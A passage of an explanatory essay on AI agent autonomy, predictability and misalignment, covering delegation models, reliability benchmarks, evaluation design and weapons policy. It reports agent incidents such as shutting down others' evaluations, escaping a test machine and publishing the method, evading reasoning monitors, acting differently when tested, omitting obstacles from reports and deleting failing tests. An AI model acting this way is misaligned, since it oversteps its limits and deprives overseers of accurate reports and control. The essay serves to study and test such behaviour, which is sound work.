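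| Erratic | 1 | 4 | 5 | Keep the decision |
| Stubborn | 2.1 | 0 | 4.41 | Keep the decision |

The erratic agent's errors vary too much, though it is no more biased than the steady one. The stubborn agent's error is perfectly predictable but still too large.

If every principal followed this rule in similar jobs, the autonomous agents would have the smallest errors, contrary to the popular view. The correlation can reverse when jobs differ, because the manager only considers whether the agent would do better than she would. In an easy job, *s* might be 0.5 and the agent's error 1, so she keeps the decision. In a hard job, *s* might be 10 and the agent's error 5, so she delegates. The autonomous agent's error would then be five times as large as the other agent's, but the difficulty of the job would explain both the error and the autonomy.

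Delegating also makes actions harder to predict, even when the agent is perfect. If the manager always chooses *μ*, anyone can predict her choice. An agent that always chooses *θ* never makes an error, but its choices have a variance of 4 for a manager who can't see *θ*. If the steady agent's random errors are unrelated to *θ*, its choices have a variance of 5, of which 4 comes from *θ*, the information the manager wanted. Delegating to the steady agent still reduces the variance of the error from 4 to 1, so the outcome becomes more predictable even though the actions become less so, as with the thermostat.

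### Partial discretion

The economist Bengt Holmström analysed a similar choice in 1977. In his model, the agent knows more than the principal but wants something slightly different, and the principal can limit which decisions the agent may make. A central finding of later research is that principals should usually give agents more discretion the more closely their aims match.

For example, suppose the right budget for a project is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, and the agent always wants to spend $10,000 more than the right amount. The principal's best rule is a spending cap of $90,000. If the agent wants $30,000 more, the best cap is $70,000. If it wants $50,000 more, the best cap is $50,000, and the agent always spends exactly that, so it has no discretion.

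A cap can make an otherwise too biased agent worth delegating to. With amounts in thousands of dollars, the agent that overspends by 30 has an average squared error of 900 without a cap. The principal's own error would be 833, so she should make the decision herself if the only alternative is full delegation. With the cap at 70, the agent's error falls to 540. How much misalignment a principal can tolerate in an autonomous agent therefore depends on the limits placed on the agent.

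*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) also finds that a principal never does worse with a more aligned agent, but can do worse with a better-informed one. More knowledge gives a misaligned agent more occasions to act on its own preference. Suppose a loan officer on commission wants to approve anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, while the bank wants at least 80%. Based on public records, an applicant has a 40% chance. An officer with a little private information might revise this to 35% or 45%, and would refuse the loan either way. A better-informed officer might revise it to 20% or 60%, and would approve the loan at 60%, against the bank's wishes.

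The simple model leaves out several things that matter, including the value of the manager's time. If deciding took time worth 1.5 on the same scale, her total loss from keeping the decision would be 5.5, and she would do better to delegate to any of the three agents. Busy principals therefore give autonomy to agents that a principal with more time would supervise.

The model also leaves out correction. The manager could subtract 2.1 from each of the stubborn agent's answers, as the shop could subtract 10 boxes from each order. But an agent that wants the higher number might learn about the correction and ask for 4.2 too much. A predictable error is therefore easier to fix when it comes from the agent's inability rather than its aim. Economists have also found exceptions to the rule about shared aims. For instance, if finding the right answer takes effort, a principal can sometimes do better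 with a slightly biased agent.

### How errors add up

In a single decision, a bias of 1 and a variance of 1 add the same amount to the average squared error. Over many decisions the bias does more damage to the total, as with the million invoice payments. After 100 decisions, a bias of 1 has added up to 100, while independent random errors with a variance of 1 have a typical total of about 10. In general, after *n* decisions:

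total from bias = *n* × *b*

typical total from random errors = √(*n* × *v*)

The bias does more damage once *n* is greater than *v*/*b*². For the erratic agent, that happens after four decisions. Misalignment that hardly matters in one decision can do a lot of damage when the agent makes thousands unsupervised.

Random errors largely cancel only if they are independent. Copies of one model had the same training, so their errors may not be independent. If the errors in any two decisions have a correlation of 0.1, the typical total error after 100 decisions rises from 10 to 33. If the correlation is 1, the total rises to 100, which is as large as the total from the bias.

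The ranking can reverse when a single mistake is irreversible. Suppose any error larger than 3, in either direction, destroys something irreplaceable. An agent with a bias of 1 and no variance will never make such an error, but an agent with no bias and normally distributed errors with a variance of 1 will make one in about 0.27% of decisions, which gives a 24% chance of at least one in 100 decisions. Both agents have the same average squared error, and the second would be much better for paying invoices.

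Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also treats reversible and irreversible harm differently. It covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company released only to selected customers. If the model tried to undermine a particular piece of safety research, Anthropic expects that people who noticed soon enough could reverse most of the harm, so catching even a small share of attempts would probably suffice. Anthropic is more cautious about a model launching a lasting copy of itself outside the company's monitoring, because a single success could have serious consequences. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also assesses the two kinds of threat separately.

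### Long tasks and frequent use

Autonomous agents tend to get longer tasks, where small errors matter more. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Mitchell and colleagues argue that cascading errors make multi-step agents more likely to produce inaccurate or irrelevant results, though they don't measure the effect. The table shows the effect on predictability, assuming the steps are independent and the forecaster knows the success rate.

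| Steps | Chance of success | Lowest Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 69 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.007 |

Lengthening a task makes its outcome less predictable only up to a point. The result of a single step is easy to forecast, but over 69 steps the agent is about as likely to fail as to succeed. By 500 steps it nearly always fails, so the outcome is predictable again.

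A supervisor who caught and corrected half of the wrong steps would raise the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 61%. Taking the supervisor away makes the task more likely to fail even though the agent hasn't changed. But an agent that corrected nine in ten of its own mistakes would succeed 90% of the time unsupervised. Capable coding agents often recover from a bad start, so the simple calculation underestimates their chance of success.

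More freedom also gives any flaw more chances to appear. Suppose an agent cheats on one job in 1,000. If a programmer has to supervise it, it may do only 20 jobs in a month, with a 2% chance of cheating at least once. If it works alone and does 2,000 jobs, the chance is 86%. The agent is equally likely to cheat on any given job in both cases, but people will hear much more about the second.

News coverage can make the three properties look correlated even when they aren't. Imagine 800 agents, with 100 in each of the eight combinations of high and low autonomy, unpredictability and misalignment. Knowing one property of an agent then tells an observer nothing about the other two. Suppose an agent makes the news only if it pursues the wrong thing, nobody saw it coming and nobody was there to stop it. Every agent in the news will then come from the 100 that are high in all three properties. Real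 coverage is less selective. Waymo's cars, for example, made the news for driving into construction zones after the company already knew about the problem. But supervised agents whose mistakes are rejected by a programmer are still likely to go unreported.

### Capability as a common cause

A more capable agent can do longer and harder jobs, so people have reason to supervise it less. It may also choose steps that they wouldn't have thought of, and do more damage if its aim is wrong. Greater capability can therefore raise autonomy, make actions less predictable and make misalignment more harmful, without any of these causing the others.

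Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* distinguishes three mechanisms. More capable AIs may be more likely to become severely misaligned without anyone noticing, partly because they can do more reasoning that people can't read. People will also use them more, with wider permissions and less checking. Finally, they are better at causing harm or escaping control if they try. Only the first makes an agent more misaligned. The second gives it more autonomy, and the third increases what it could do if it were already misaligned.

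The post also gives rough guesses at the total risk if a developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. The author puts this risk at the equivalent of a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover for AIs that triple the speed of AI research, 5% for AIs that speed it up tenfold, and 25% for AIs that can just about automate it completely. The author calls these estimates very uncertain, but AIs may be close to the lowest of these speed-ups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the independent evaluator METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times inside Anthropic, and possibly as much as 3, though METR and the post may not measure speed-up in exactly the same way.

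Anthropic made the argument about one of its own models in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on how it tested the model and what it found. Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far by a significant margin, on essentially every dimension it could measure, but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. The company compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger because people hire experts for harder climbs.

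The card gives three reasons. A capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad intention or badly misunderstands a request. It often works in ways that the average user finds less intuitive, which makes casual oversight harder. And because it is useful when left alone, people have an incentive to watch it less. These reasons concern, respectively, the harm misalignment can do, the predictability of actions, and autonomy, and all three can hold even if the model is no more misaligned than its predecessors.

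Some invented figures show how this can happen.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per week | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Jobs in which it misbehaves | 1% | 0.2% |
| Misbehaviour that nobody stops | 50% | 80% |
| Harm each time | $100 | $1,000 |
| Expected harm per week | $500 | $16,000 |

The newer model misbehaves a fifth as often but causes 32 times as much harm in total. Heavier use explains only part of the increase, because the expected harm per job also rises from $0.50 to $1.60. The company could reverse much of the increase without retraining the model, by restoring supervision or narrowing the model's permissions.

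The incidents in the card fit the pattern fairly well. When a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations that other people were running, despite warnings to be careful. Another time, it escaped from a secured test computer as requested, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. It now tested the model's alignment for 24 hours before allowing it into internal agent tools. It also urged outside users not to deploy the model where reckless actions could cause harm that was hard to reverse.

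Anthropic admitted that it struggled to reproduce, in its automated audits, the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents happened. All the versions Anthropic had used, including those behind the incidents, had looked safer than the previous model on tests of propensity. So "best-aligned" may partly mean best-aligned in short tests, and the model's propensities on long tasks may have been worse than its scores suggested. In that case, the guide argument would still hold but would explain less of the risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, agreed that the model looked highly aligned for practical purposes.

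Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The *Alignment Risk Update* adds that Anthropic would probably rate the risk higher for a much more capable model with similar propensities, so safeguards have to improve faster than before just to keep the risk low.

Later system cards support the argument less directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, calls the model the most capable Sonnet so far and rates its alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". By then Mythos 5 was slightly behind its predecessor, Mythos Preview, on alignment tests, as Anthropic acknowledged, so a newer model isn't always better aligned. Anthropic later raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, but it attributed the change to its own uncertainty after the incidents in misconfigured security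 tests, which is a different reason from the one about the guide. In November, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk from Mythos 5.2 was still low.

### Teams of agents

Each agent in a team can be well aligned while the team as a whole is not. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In this exercise, missed cases were fatal, treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

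It was impossible to meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how far to sacrifice one goal for the other. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another.

With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. Greater capability didn't always mean a larger gap, though. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.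 A company that had tested only the single agent couldn't have predicted how a team would behave, and testing a team on one task wouldn't have reliably predicted its behavior on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. Coders kept to their own modules. Teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the Claude model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its labels with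 quotations. On the recommender, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly.

No person supervised the steps of either the single agents or the teams, so a difference in human supervision can't explain the gap. The gap also doesn't require any coder to have a bad goal. Principals often want an agent to keep to its assigned module, and an agent that rewrites others' work can also do harm. Each coder can be aligned with its assignment while the team neglects something that nobody was assigned.

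Whether the teams were misaligned depends on what the principal wanted, and the instructions didn't rank the two goals. The researchers used the single agent's balance between them as the standard. This is reasonable when a missed case means a death, but a news site that cared mainly about views might have preferred the teams' recommenders. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

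The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, meaning a coder who was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A company that counts AI reviewers as supervision could therefore lower its agents' autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale without making the team any safer.

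## How to test the three properties separately

A company that wants to know whether its repair agent can work alone usually gives it test jobs and counts how many it completes. That score mainly measures capability. It doesn't show whether the agent would fail the same jobs tomorrow, or what it does when cheating is easier than doing the work. It also doesn't show how autonomous the agent will be, because the company decides that afterwards.

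### Two agents with the same record

Suppose two agents do the same ten tasks, and each breaks a rule in 20% of its runs. Agent A always breaks it on tasks 3 and 7 and never on the other eight. Agent B has a 20% chance of breaking it in each run, whatever the task. If a tester runs each task once, both agents break the rule twice on average, and the tester can't tell which is which. On a second pass, agent A breaks the rule on tasks 3 and 7 again, while agent B has less than a 1% chance of repeating exactly the same two violations.

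Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, express the difference in a formula. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, then for that task

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Here, keeping the rule counts as success. For agent A, *p* is always 1 or 0, and both give a consistency of 1. For agent B, *p* is 0.8 on every task, which gives 0.36. The formula is the same as 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), so it falls as the lowest Brier loss, *p*(1 − *p*), rises.

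| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that break the rule | 20% | 20% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Variance between tasks | 0.16 | 0 |
| Variance between runs of the same task | 0 | 0.16 |
| Lowest Brier loss, knowing each task's record | 0 | 0.16 |

The company can keep agent A away from tasks 3 and 7, or find out what goes wrong on them. Running those tasks again won't help. Agent B has no particular task to exclude, but if it only proposes actions, taking the majority of five runs would cut violations from 20% to about 6%. If it acts directly, somebody has to check every run or limit what the agent can do. Neither pattern shows whether an agent is misaligned. Agent A may have misread the rule on two tasks, or it may have learned that breaking the rule gets better results on them.

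Real agents show both patterns. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task. On 18 tasks of one type, GLM-5.3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 failed every attempt. On 48 tasks of another type, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% but all three times on only 31%. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100 over five runs, but 16 of its 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* found that a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in repeated runs, but only 12 every time.

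### The reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. From GAIA, they used 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

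Each agent did each task five times. The team set the temperature to 0 on models that supported it, so most of the remaining variation in those models came from sources such as rounding on shared servers. They also reworded the tasks, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each run they asked the agent how confident it was. This gave twelve measures under four headings.

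| Heading | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same result, use similar actions and cost about the same |
| Robustness | The success rate under faults, new data formats or rewording, as a share of the normal rate |
| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how serious the breaches are |

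Overall reliability is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

Their main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, success rates range from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

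Part of that contrast comes from the averaging. Claude 3 Haiku, the weakest agent, already scored 0.92 for robustness, so a third of its overall score had almost no room to improve. Its predictability was 0.43, about half the best agent's 0.84. The overall reliability score doesn't show that difference, much as a success rate doesn't show the difference between agents A and B.

The table shows three of the models in more detail, with data from the tracker's *Benchmark* page for GAIA and its τ-bench pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate. Discrimination is the AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

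| Model | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

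Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs vary more. But an agent that always fails is also consistent. Claude 3 Haiku, which failed consistently, scored 0.84 for consistency on GAIA, matching the highest score of any model. The four most accurate models scored 0.83 or 0.84 because they succeeded consistently, and the ten models with accuracy in between scored from 0.58 to 0.82.

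*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), however, tested agents on reproducing published research and found that the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. When Graham and colleagues reanalysed the data from the *Hot Mess* study, they found that larger models gave more consistent answers. Size is therefore a poor guide to consistency, and a company has to measure consistency for the agent and job it has in mind.

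The consistency formula also overstates the consistency of erratic agents when there are only a few runs. With five runs per task, agent B would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and an agent that tossed a coin on every task would average 0.2. An earlier version understated consistency because it gave a task a score of 0 unless all five runs agreed. The team changed it after four readers pointed out the mistake, so its older and newer consistency figures are not comparable.

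The agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. Most were robust to failing tools, but some did much worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. This matters for supervision as well as testing, because an agent that follows a rule in one wording may not follow it in another.

On safety, recent models broke far fewer rules. On τ-bench, an AI judge found violations in about 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's tasks and 6% of GPT-5.5's. But GPT-5.5's violations were almost as severe, averaging 0.6 against Claude 3 Haiku's 0.7 on a scale where 1 is the worst. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues argue that measures like these could have given early warning of incidents such as the deletion of a database by Replit's agent. This is plausible, but they made the argument after the incident and didn't test that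 agent.

### Whose forecast counts

In this study, "predictability" means that an agent can tell, after finishing the work, when it is likely to have failed. The working definition of unpredictability doesn't require the forecaster to be the agent; it could be anyone. An agent can therefore do badly by one definition and well by the other.

Suppose agents A and B both say they are 80% confident after every run. Both are perfectly calibrated, because each keeps the rule 80% of the time, but neither can tell its good runs from its bad ones. The study's formula would give both a predictability of 1 − 0.16, or 0.84. Yet someone who has watched agent A do the ten tasks once can forecast its next ten results perfectly, and no one can do that for agent B. The study's *consistency* score does distinguish them.

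In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, the agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and none was clearly better than guessing at telling its successes from its failures. An outsider who predicted success for every run would have been right 93% of the time.

An agent's knowledge of its own limits is still useful, because the agent can ask for help when it expects to fail. In the study, calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, the ability to tell which answers are wrong, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was better calibrated than GPT-5.2 but slightly worse at discrimination. A manager who knows that an agent fails 37% of the time can plan for failures, but choosing which jobs to send to a person requires knowing which ones the agent will fail.

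None of the four headings covers alignment. Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, to mean that failures do limited harm, and warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. The uptime agent that disables every security update would do well on all three, and its safety score would drop only if someone had written a rule about updates.

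### What a time horizon measures

The time horizon, from the evaluator METR, is one of the best-known measures of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert would take, and defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, testers run each model about eight times on each task, time people on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the model's success to the logarithm of the human time. The best models had a horizon of around 110 minutes when *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

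A 12-hour horizon measures an agent's capability and doesn't show that the agent can be left alone for 12 hours. The 12 hours are how long the work would take a person, and the agent may take much more or much less. A company can also require human approval for the actions of an agent with a 12-hour horizon, which gives it very little autonomy.

It is also a horizon for succeeding half the time, which would be far too low for most unsupervised work. Suppose the odds of success double whenever the task is half as long. An agent with a 12-hour horizon then has these shorter horizons at higher success rates:

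| Success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 99% | 7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 43 seconds |

The real curve may have a different slope or be less smooth. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

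A horizon doesn't show how predictable the agent is either. One agent might solve half of all 12-hour tasks every time and never solve the rest, while a second agent solves each of these tasks half the time. Both have a 12-hour horizon, but on those tasks the first agent's consistency is 1 and the second's is 0.

Even as a measure of capability, METR's time horizon has become uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is so wide because few of the test tasks are long enough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the growth rate hardly changes under different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans, but that a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and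 colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

### When an agent notices the test

A propensity test gives an agent a choice between two actions and records which one it takes. The result means little unless the agent is able to take either action. A model that can't find the hidden answers to an exam will never copy them, even if it is willing to. A tester can check that the agent is able to take the forbidden action by asking it to do so in a closed copy of the test.

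A test of capability can also measure a propensity by accident. When Rabanser's team audited their GAIA tests, they found that agents could reach a file that held the correct answers, and that many agents went straight to websites that had copied the answers. Some file paths also contained the benchmark's name, from which an agent could infer that it was being tested. An agent could therefore answer correctly because it was good at research or because it was willing to look up the answer. The team removed the answers and the benchmark's name, and blocked the common answer sites.

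OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) shows why propensities need several scores. In November, the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A single alignment score might have shown no change. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding software substantially reduced these omissions. The tendency therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, so a company should test the combination it will use.

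The system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes its good results harder to interpret. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *a* of its test runs:

measured rate = *a* × (rate when it suspects) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it doesn't)

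Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves in 5% of other runs. Raising *a*, the share of test runs in which it suspects a test, from 20% to 60% then halves the measured rate of misbehaviour, from 4% to 2%, without changing the model's behaviour in real use.

These figures are invented, and the drop in GPT-6.2 Astra's improper actions may be a real improvement. Phan and colleagues' agents were no more honest when they suspected a test. A developer can still report the two rates separately and make its tests look more like ordinary work. Neither step fully solves the problem, because a model may suspect a test without showing it.

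### Changing one thing at a time

A better test of the repair agent would vary supervision, repetition and conflict of aims independently. The company could run the agent on 20 known faults, each under four conditions. These conditions combine two levels of supervision (a programmer approves every edit, or nobody does) with two rules for accepting a repair (the company accepts an unfinished repair with an honest report, or it counts the job only if every test passes). Under the second rule, the agent's apparent goal may conflict with what the company wants, because the agent could reach that goal by deleting a failing test.

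In all four conditions, the company forbids the agent from deleting tests. The faults are the same in each condition, so harder faults can't explain a difference between conditions. With ten runs of each fault in each condition, the experiment takes 800 runs. The company should record every attempt to delete a test, including those the programmer rejects, because counting only the approved deletions would measure the programmer's decisions as well as the agent's.

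The table shows how often three invented agents try to delete a test.

| Agent | Supervised, no conflict | Supervised, conflict | Alone, no conflict | Alone, conflict | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Corner-cutting | 0% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Watchful | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 10% |

The three agents would get the same overall score. The careless agent's attempts to break the rule don't depend on whether the rule conflicts with its goal, so they look more like mistakes. The corner-cutting agent breaks the rule when that serves its apparent goal, whether or not anyone is watching, so a supervisor would catch it. The watchful agent also breaks the rule to serve its apparent goal, but only when nobody is watching. A company that tested it under supervision would see no violations until after it gave the agent more autonomy.

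Repeating the runs shows whether an agent deletes tests on the same faults each time, which these averages can't show. The watchful agent's 40% could mean that it deletes a test in all ten runs of the same eight faults, with a consistency of 1, or in four runs out of ten on every fault, with a consistency of 0.04. In the first case, the company can look for what those eight faults have in common.

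The results would still need interpretation. An agent that deletes a test under pressure may have misunderstood which instruction took priority. That explanation becomes more likely if the agent reports the deletion and less likely if it hides it. The ten runs of one fault also don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence about other faults. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates an agent's variation between runs from differences between tasks and from uncertainty in the final estimate.

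*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a similar approach to reporting. Testers report each measure separately, with no combined score, and set the lowest acceptable result for each before the runs begin. This prevents a company from using a good result on one measure to excuse a bad result on another.

Detecting small differences requires many runs. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which summarises an analysis of a 500-task benchmark, testers need about 9 runs of the whole benchmark to detect a 2-point improvement. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples the number of runs needed, to about 36.

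### How many clean runs are enough

Rare failures are harder still to rule out. If an agent fails in a fraction *r* of its runs, independently, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a simple approximation:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

300 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. An agent that does 2,000 jobs a month could still fail about 20 times. To bring the limit below one failure in 2,000 jobs, the company would need about 6,000 runs without a failure.

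The choice of tasks matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose an agent always fails on 1% of tasks and never on the rest, as agent A did on a larger scale. A company that runs ten tasks 30 times each has about a 90% chance of picking none of the tasks the agent fails on, and so seeing no failures in 300 runs. If it runs 300 different tasks once each, that chance falls to about 5%. Repeating tasks measures consistency, but a company looking for rare failures should use most of its runs on new tasks.

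The rule also assumes that real jobs resemble the test jobs and that the agent behaves the same way in both. If an agent can tell when it is being tested, 300 clean runs give an upper bound on its failure rate in tests but may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

### Reliability requirements and autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, they argue, but is unacceptable if its output takes effect without review.

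The requirement rises quickly. The rate of failures that take effect is the agent's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures its supervisor misses. Suppose the company can accept one harmful edit in 1,000 jobs.

| Supervision | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean test runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer who catches 90% of bad edits | 1% | 300 |
| A reviewer who catches 50% | 0.2% | 1,500 |
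| No reviewer | 0.1% | 3,000 |

In a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan set a higher standard for high-stakes autonomous work. They think the pattern of an agent's failures would stop mattering only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. Showing the upper figure by testing alone would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. That much testing would be excessive for work where the company can undo mistakes cheaply. The company could limit the agent's permissions instead.

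The table also assumes that the company knows how good its reviewer is. Someone who approves every edit without reading it catches no bad edits, so the bottom row applies even though a person is formally in charge. The company can test the reviewer by planting bad edits among the real ones and counting how many the reviewer approves.

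## Autonomous weapons: a debate that separates autonomy from unpredictability

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss weapons that choose their own targets. They have a practical reason to treat autonomy and unpredictability separately. Many navies rely on guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot, so a ban on every unsupervised weapon would have little chance of being adopted. Governments might be more willing to ban weapons whose effects nobody can foresee.

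### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, published its recommendations to governments on 12 May 2021. It describes autonomous weapons as ones that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A person switches the weapon on, and its sensors later trigger a strike on whatever matches a general "target profile", such as the shape and heat of a tank. The ICRC wants binding law with three parts:

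- **A ban on unpredictable weapons.** "Unpredictable autonomous weapon systems should be expressly ruled out", meaning those "designed or used" so that "their effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".
- **A ban on targeting people.** This covers autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons".
- **Restrictions on the rest.** These would limit the types of target, how long and how widely an army uses the weapon, and its use near civilians. People would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

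Autonomy determines which weapons the rules cover, and unpredictability is one of two grounds for banning a weapon. The other ground, targeting people, applies however predictable the weapon is, so a sentry gun that shot every intruder exactly as forecast would still be banned. The rules limit the remaining weapons to specified operating conditions, much as a robotaxi is limited.

The ICRC has not always separated the two properties so clearly. In a paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2019) wrote that the consequences of using autonomous weapons "are unpredictable", because the user is uncertain of the specific target and the timing. All autonomous weapons involve that uncertainty by definition, so a ban on unpredictable ones would ban them all. The 2021 wording avoids this problem by referring to a weapon's *effects* and by adding the word "sufficiently". For example, a ship's crew can't know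 which missile their gun will hit, or when, but they can be fairly sure that it will hit only fast objects flying towards the ship.

The words "or used" matter too. They mean that the same weapon could be legal at sea and illegal beside a busy airport.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The first version dates from 2012, and in March the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the 2023 version as the latest.

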